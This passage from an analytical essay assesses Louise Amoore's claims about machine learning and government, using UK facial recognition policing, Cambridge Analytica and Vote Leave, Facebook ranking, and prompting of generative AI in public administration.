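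The Police National Database's facial search tool, a separate system, has a much worse record. It lets officers compare a picture of a suspect with more than 19 million custody photographs, and it also has an adjustable threshold. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the tool. At a lower threshold, searches for people who were not in the database returned a wrong candidate 0.04% of the time for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women.

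Police leaders responded to evidence of bias by raising the threshold, then reversed this after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. The change back did not come from machine learning. Officials chose the lower threshold knowing what effect it would have and on whom. This episode is better evidence for Amoore's worry about the "violences of the modified weight" than anything in the Bridges case, although the police modified a threshold rather than a weight.

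Oversight was slow. In *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy head of the data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), said that the ICO had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, by Preston, Lowe and colleagues, sets out elected police and crime commissioners' criticism of the "in-built bias" of a tool already in operational use. The government has bought a replacement that it describes as free of bias, and forces can start to introduce it in 2027, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

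Live scanning has meanwhile become routine. From October 2025 to March 2026, the Metropolitan Police ran a pilot with cameras mounted on street furniture in Croydon, south London. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras, and police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people. The force then planned to install similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026 (SC Media, *London police to expand live facial recognition use*, 2026). The Home Office cites a 10.5% fall in crime in the Croydon area, but without a comparison with similar places, this does not show that the cameras caused the fall.

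The courts have accepted the practice so long as police forces write down clear enough rules. In February 2024 the software matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with his brother, who was on bail on suspicion of seriously injuring him. Officers doubted the match but still questioned Thompson and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, dismissed a challenge he brought with Silkie Carlo of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The Metropolitan Police had rewritten its policy after they sued, and the judges held that the new version gave officers no unlawful discretion.

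The ruling is narrower than it sounds because the claimants did not argue that the scanning was disproportionate, which left significant questions unanswered (Page, 2026, *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*). The judges also called the risk of race discrimination "no more than faintly asserted" (quoted in Biometric Update, *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*). The claimants planned to appeal (Starkey, 2026, *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*).

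In November 2026 ministers promised a specific law, independent tests for bias and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a police force that broke the rules. Two weeks later they had not put the bill before Parliament. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomed the plan but asked how it would define necessity and proportionality, and noted that practice differed between forces. Under the proposal, police could use the cameras only when they believed that wanted people "could be present" in an area. Amoore's word "possibilistic" fits the proposed law well, because wanted people could nearly always be present on a busy London street.

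"Indefinite trial" describes police use of live facial recognition less well than it did in 2022. The government pays for the vans, forces have standing policies, and few people in policing now treat the technology as an experiment. The phrase does describe how the technology reached this point. Nine years after the first South Wales deployments there is still no dedicated statute, and each pilot has led to wider use before Parliament has decided whether it wants the technology. But ministers and chief constables brought this about, and they would have done so in much the same way with software that never changed.

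### Cambridge Analytica and Vote Leave

Amoore opens her article with the campaigns of 2016. In her account, "deep neural networks" extracted features from voters' data and sorted people into clusters for targeted advertising. The firm Cambridge Analytica used such models to discourage Black Americans from voting for Hillary Clinton, and similar networks were "powering the Vote Leave campaign" in the UK's referendum on EU membership. She adds that the racist abuse that followed became "a useful violent data stream" for refining the profile of people susceptible to racist messages.

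Amoore relies mainly on Christopher Wylie, Cambridge Analytica's former head of research, for what the models could do. He wrote of building "the first prototype of the artificial society". Wylie left in 2014, so his account is evidence of the firm's ambitions but not of what it ran two years later.

The ICO had much better access, having seized about 700 terabytes of data from the firm and its parent, SCL. The Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, reported the results to MPs in October 2020. Her staff found mostly standard methods from freely available software libraries. The models had some success with people whose data had trained them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. The firm appeared to have exaggerated in claiming 5,000 data points on every American adult, and some of its own staff were sceptical.

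SCL probably experimented with neural networks, since the report states that the company tried different "activation functions", which are components of such networks, like the squashing function in the loan example. But neither the ICO nor anything Amoore cites establishes that deep networks produced the voter categories the campaigns used.

Amoore has the wrong firm for the referendum. Denham found that Cambridge Analytica took no part beyond some early enquiries about data from the UK Independence Party. Vote Leave, whose campaign director was Dominic Cummings, paid about £2.7 million to AggregateIQ, a small Canadian company that placed its online advertisements. AggregateIQ had also built software for SCL, which helps to explain the confusion, but the ICO treated them as separate companies. Some Vote Leave advertisements were divisive, such as those warning that Turkey was about to join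 the EU, but people wrote them, and no published evidence shows that a deep neural network run by the campaign chose who saw them.

The account of voter deterrence is better supported. In September 2020 Channel 4 News obtained a database from the Trump campaign that covered nearly 200 million Americans. An algorithm had divided voters in 16 contested states into eight groups, one of them labelled "Deterrence", for people who the campaign hoped would stay at home. That group included 3.5 million Black Americans. In Georgia, Black people were 32% of the population but 61% of the group. The Trump campaign denied trying to suppress votes. The label shows that somebody chose deterrence as a goal, but the database cannot show how many people saw a discouraging advertisement or stayed at home because of one. Black turnout did fall in 2016, but Barack Obama was no longer on the ballot, and several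 states had tightened their voting rules.

### Whether division pays

Much of the danger would remain without deep learning. Georgia records race on its electoral register, so a campaign there can find Black voters without a model. Where a register doesn't record race, simple statistics can infer it. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, applied regression, a method much older than deep learning, to the Facebook "likes" of 58,000 volunteers. Their model could tell a Black American from a white one in 95% of cases. Old divisions are useful data for anyone who wants to exploit them, but the fact that simpler methods can do this weakens Amoore's contrast between the rules-based past and the machine learning present.

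Amoore's stronger claim is that the system learns from *new* disorder, such as the abuse after the referendum. She gives no example of anyone using that abuse to refine a voter profile, and Vote Leave had no more votes to win after 23 June 2016. The most likely place to find such learning is Facebook, which chose which users saw each advertisement partly by predicting who would click. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (He et al., 2014) describes a system that combined decision trees with logistic regression and could update part of itself almost continuously from new clicks. If an advertisement about Turkey made people angry enough to click, a system of this kind would have found similar people to show it to. This deployed system did modify itself through exposure to the public, as Amoore says, but it belonged to an advertising business and worked without a deep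 network.

A later case at Facebook is a fairer test of her idea. In 2017 the company's engineers began to count each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five "likes" when ranking posts in users' feeds. Its researchers found that posts with angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, and in September 2020 the company cut the value of the angry face to zero. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus of the *Washington Post* reported this from internal documents in 2021. They wrote that after the change users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and used Facebook just as much as before.

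## Resistance, scholarly responses and generative AI

Amoore ends her article by asking how people can oppose a system that turns their opposition into more data, and she proposes "interruption" as a remedy. She draws on the philosopher Judith Butler, who argues that people gathering in a public square make a claim simply by appearing together. Amoore fears that if cameras score everyone's face, the gathering becomes just another cluster of attributes.

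### Interruption

The term "interruption" comes from the critic Walter Benjamin, writing about the playwright Bertolt Brecht. Brecht wanted audiences to notice that his characters could have acted differently, so he kept interrupting the action. In Benjamin's example, a stranger opens the door on a family quarrel just as a mother is about to throw a bronze bust at her daughter. The stranger sees a situation that needs explaining. Brecht asked actors to perform so that "the alternative emerges as clearly as possible", and Amoore wants people to look at algorithms the same way. For her, interrupting a system means finding the points where it could have produced another output and arguing about them as political decisions. She prefers the term to "disruption", which she associates with technology companies that break things on purpose.

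Amoore gives no procedure, but the loan example suggests one. People chose to predict default, selected the past records and set the threshold. Suppose the bank scores 1,000 applicants, and 220 score above 0.6 and 90 above 0.75. The choice between those two thresholds decides the outcome for 130 people. An official could refuse to approve such a system until the engineers had listed the settings they rejected and how many people each would have affected. If a public body ran the system, a judge could ask why it chose 0.6, and a campaigner could publish the answer.

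Something like this interruption happened when journalists reported that police leaders had returned to a lower threshold for the database search tool. Readers could see that the lower setting was a decision without needing an explanation of the network. But interruption depends on disclosure, and outsiders cannot say what the alternatives were while the Home Office withholds its visa-routing tables.

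### Heavier weights

Amoore also wants the weights in a model to become "heavier and more burdensome". For her, a weight carries the burden of a rejected visa application or a face captured at a protest, though engineers talk about adjusting one as a small matter. She connects this to the anthropologist Ann Laura Stoler's idea of "duress", the lasting pressure that colonial rule leaves on people's lives.

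This demand is hard to apply literally, because a large network has billions of weights and engineers can seldom trace one person's refusal to any one of them. It makes more sense for the numbers that people choose themselves.

Such numbers appear whenever a system has several objectives, as most real ones do. Suppose a department wants a visa model to make few errors and also to treat two groups of applicants equally. Model A gets 10% of cases wrong, and its rates of wrongful refusal for the two groups differ by 12 percentage points. Model B gets 12% wrong, with a difference of 3 points. Engineers can combine the objectives into one score, where lower is better:

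$$J = \text{error} + \lambda \times \text{difference}$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.1, model A scores 11.2 and model B 12.3, so A wins. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, they score 16 and 13.5, so B wins. The choice changes when $\lambda$ passes 2/9, or about 0.22.

Amoore's picture of a single target output is therefore too simple, since the department had two aims, but it is partly right, because the engineers had to merge them into one number before the computer could choose. Because training does not determine $\lambda$, somebody has to decide how many extra errors to accept for a fairer system, and that person can be asked to defend the decision in public.

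### Is the law enough?

Amoore doubts that regulation or "AI ethics" can deal with these problems. She thinks both assume a settled idea of good government against which officials can check a machine, while deep learning generates new ideas of what counts as good or normal. She asks critics to name harms "beyond the conventions of privacy, data protection, and existing bodies of rights". She wrote this while a member of the Home Office's own ethics group.

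The challenges to the Streaming Tool and to South Wales Police partly support Amoore's argument. Both the Home Office and the police went on to use the disputed methods with better justifications, and no court decided whether Britain should have such systems at all.

But interruption needs the information that these cases made authorities collect, such as evidence on whether software is biased and equality assessments for visa profiles. Authorities have to collect it because of existing rights. Amoore may well be right that these rights are insufficient, but her remedy would be much weaker without them.

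The law can control a technology even if the two rest on different kinds of knowledge. The EU's AI Act forbids companies from building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or CCTV, and a regulator can enforce that without inspecting the model's weights. Parliament could ban live facial recognition in the same way, but the obstacle is that ministers want to use it.

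### Readers and rivals

No one appears to have published a sustained rebuttal of Amoore's article. Independent scholars writing on how states use AI to see and govern populations have cited it as a premise, repeating almost word for word her claim that machine learning "does not merely change the political technologies" of government. These citations are evidence that the idea has spread, but they don't test whether it is right.

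Amoore, Campolo and colleagues (2024) cite the article in *A world model* when they write that "many legal challenges" have removed nationality from government algorithms. The article describes only one such challenge, the Streaming Tool case, which no court decided. The same European Research Council grant supported both works, so *A world model* does not independently confirm the article.

LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees* supports the general idea. It presents an argument from public management research that AI can reshape how governments define social problems, as well as help them deliver policies.

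The main rival accounts explain some of Amoore's cases better than hers does, though they are not replies to her. In *From rules to examples* (2023), Alexander Campolo, her co-author on *A world model*, and Katia Schwerzmann compare the authority of rules with the authority of examples. An official can quote a rule, and an applicant can dispute its wording. Examples have authority because they seem to come straight from the world, even though people collected and labelled them. Campolo and Schwerzmann note that rules and examples coexist in practice. Visa routing fits this well, since officials took past refusals and asylum claims as evidence of risk, then acted on them through written conditions.

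In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (2023), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the sociologist Marion Fourcade see more continuity. They treat algorithmic classification as partly an addition to the sorting that bureaucracies have always done. One important difference is that people grouped together by a model usually don't know it, whereas a woman whom the state classes as a single parent knows her category and can organise with others in it. This explains the tenants' difficulty in the loan example without any claim about the end of the postwar order.

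Claudia Aradau and Tobias Blanke's *Algorithmic Reason* (2022), a work of international relations, studies public controversies and the engineers, activists, scientists and workers who take part in them. Resistance is therefore part of their account from the start, whereas Amoore turns to it only in her last pages, after describing a form of politics that seems to leave little room for it.

### Zero shot politics

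*A world model* extends Amoore's argument to generative AI, which produces text, images and other material. The loan model estimates the chance of default given an application. A generative model estimates how its training data as a whole are distributed, then draws new examples from that estimate. For a text of $n$ words, a language model such as GPT-3 uses

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

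which multiplies together the probability of each word given the words before it. (In practice the units are often fragments of words.) After "the application is", a model might give "refused" a probability of 0.5, "granted" 0.3 and "incomplete" 0.2. It usually picks at random according to these probabilities, so the same request can produce different answers.

Engineers first train such a model on a vast body of text. They can then fine-tune it for a particular job by adjusting its weights with a smaller set of examples. But a user can also just describe the job in ordinary language, in a request called a prompt. Researchers call the task "zero-shot" if the prompt contains no worked examples.

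Amoore and colleagues use "zero shot politics" to mean a way of governing that promises a response to any situation, including new ones. Critics can at least check the past applications used to fine-tune a visa model for bias, but they have no such task-specific records to examine when an official prompts a general model about a visa. The article mentions a Cabinet Office trial of a tool called Red Box to draft answers to parliamentary questions. Amoore and her colleagues fear that a decision about closing a hospital will start from a range of possibilities that a model has already limited.

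Their main example is a demonstration video by the software company Palantir. A military operator asks a language model for three courses of action "to target this enemy equipment", and it proposes an air attack, long-range artillery or a tactical team. Amoore and colleagues say this radically forecloses other decisions, and ask what distribution of data would make the model suggest de-escalation. The example does show other decisions being foreclosed, but mostly by the operator's prompt, which asked only for ways to attack. The same model would probably have suggested de-escalation if the operator had asked for every option, including doing nothing.

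A second example concerns nationality. Researchers at Stanford, led by Sang Michael Xie, showed how a model could complete "Marie Curie was" with "Polish" after two examples giving the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi. Amoore and colleagues infer that a model can learn nationality as a latent, or hidden, concept without any specific input for it. Xie's explanation is that the model works out which concept $c$ the examples share:

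$$p(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_c p(\text{answer}\mid c,\text{prompt})\;p(c\mid\text{prompt})$$

Suppose that "Polish" has a probability of 0.8 if the prompt is about nationality and 0.01 otherwise. Without examples, the model gives nationality a probability of 0.1, so the chance of "Polish" is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.09. The two examples raise the probability of nationality to 0.9 and the chance of "Polish" to about 0.72. The 0.8 stays the same because the training text had already linked Curie with Poland, and the examples only indicated which fact to supply.

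So the experiment doesn't show that a model can infer nationality without any clues to it. The worry about asylum cases still stands, because interview transcripts are full of place names, languages and events from which a model could easily infer where someone comes from, even if an official had deleted the nationality field.

Amoore later applied "zero shot politics" to a decision by HMRC, the UK tax authority, to stop child benefit for about 35,000 families because incomplete travel data suggested that they had emigrated. Many had come home by a different route. She pointed out that HMRC's Connect system uses machine learning, and suggested that such errors may even be useful to a politics of austerity. But she did not show that Connect or a language model had selected the families, and a simple rule that stops payments when records show a departure and no return would produce the same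 mistake. HMRC also apologised, which is hard to reconcile with her claim that this way of governing is "indifferent to accuracy".

### One target, one output?

Amoore's 2022 account fits general-purpose language models badly. Such a model is trained towards a target, predicting the next word, but no minister chose that target and it is unrelated to immigration or hospital beds. Officials no longer have to start with a cap on immigration and work back to the model's weights. They can ask an open question and get several answers.

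The second half of Amoore's "double foreclosure" also weakens. A language model can develop at length the tenants' argument about insecure work, for which the loan model had no input. It may do so badly, or the bank may never ask it to, but the lack of a dedicated input no longer excludes the argument.

Amoore and her colleagues change the account accordingly, largely replacing the target output with the "underlying distribution" of the data and giving the prompt much of the experimental role that the indefinite trial had before. They keep the claim about foreclosure and the claim that a model can approximate a fit to "any problem", although the mathematics no more supports the latter now than in 2022. They also remain unclear about cause. In a footnote they deny any causal relation between technical and political ideas, but in the abstract they write that generative AI "gives rise to" political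 logics.

The 2024 article is more open about the limits of the technology. It points to gaps between what people claim these models can do and what they can do, and looks for political opportunities in those gaps. It also calls the answers a model did not give "discarded alternatives". This makes interruption easier to picture, since anyone with access can rerun or reword a request.

### The politics of the prompt

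Amoore took this further with Campolo, Benjamin Jacobsen, Ludovico Rella and S. J. Bennett in *Politics of the Prompt* (*Economy and Society*, 2025). The paper treats prompting as a political technique at a time when generative AI is entering bureaucratic and democratic government. Amoore describes the issue as how "the prompt comes to define and circumscribe the political". Eryk Salvaggio, who writes about AI and politics, took from it that the constraints of prompting change the relationship between government workers and government. *Policy-as-Skill* (2026), an engineering design for decision support with fixed controls and an audit trail, also cites the paper.

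Two officials might use the same model to prepare advice for their ministers on a hospital. One asks it to summarise the case for closure. The other asks for ways to provide emergency care in the town, including keeping the hospital open. The first official's minister receives a good argument for closure and may never see the alternative. This is close to retroactive design because the request already contains the solution, but here an ordinary sentence in the prompt sets the solution, a role Amoore attributed to the model's weights.

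*A world model* suggests that prompts erode the distinction between training a model and using it. Prompts let users redirect a model without retraining it, but a prompt alone doesn't change the model's weights. The company that provides the model may later train on the conversation, but that is a separate step.

Mushkani (2026), in *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons*, notes that changing the prompt can substantially change the output even when the weights and input records stay the same. He wants public bodies to treat prompts as governed documents because they contain instructions about roles, ways of framing decisions and claims about value. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* also lists the phrasing of a question among the influences on what a chatbot shows, leaves out or presents as consensus. The most practical form of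 interruption is probably for a department to publish its prompts, along with the answers to two or three different wordings. This would give critics more to argue with than any list of weights.

A department can publish the question its official typed, but the company that owns the model still decides how to train it and what hidden instructions to add. Burkhardt and Rieder (2024) argue in *Foundation models are platform models* that prompting lets many people build on the same few models, which strengthens the large technology companies that own them. The New Statesman (2026) asked people involved with AI in British government whether adopting AI wholesale hands power to models built in the United States and China, and even the most optimistic agreed this was a reasonable argument.
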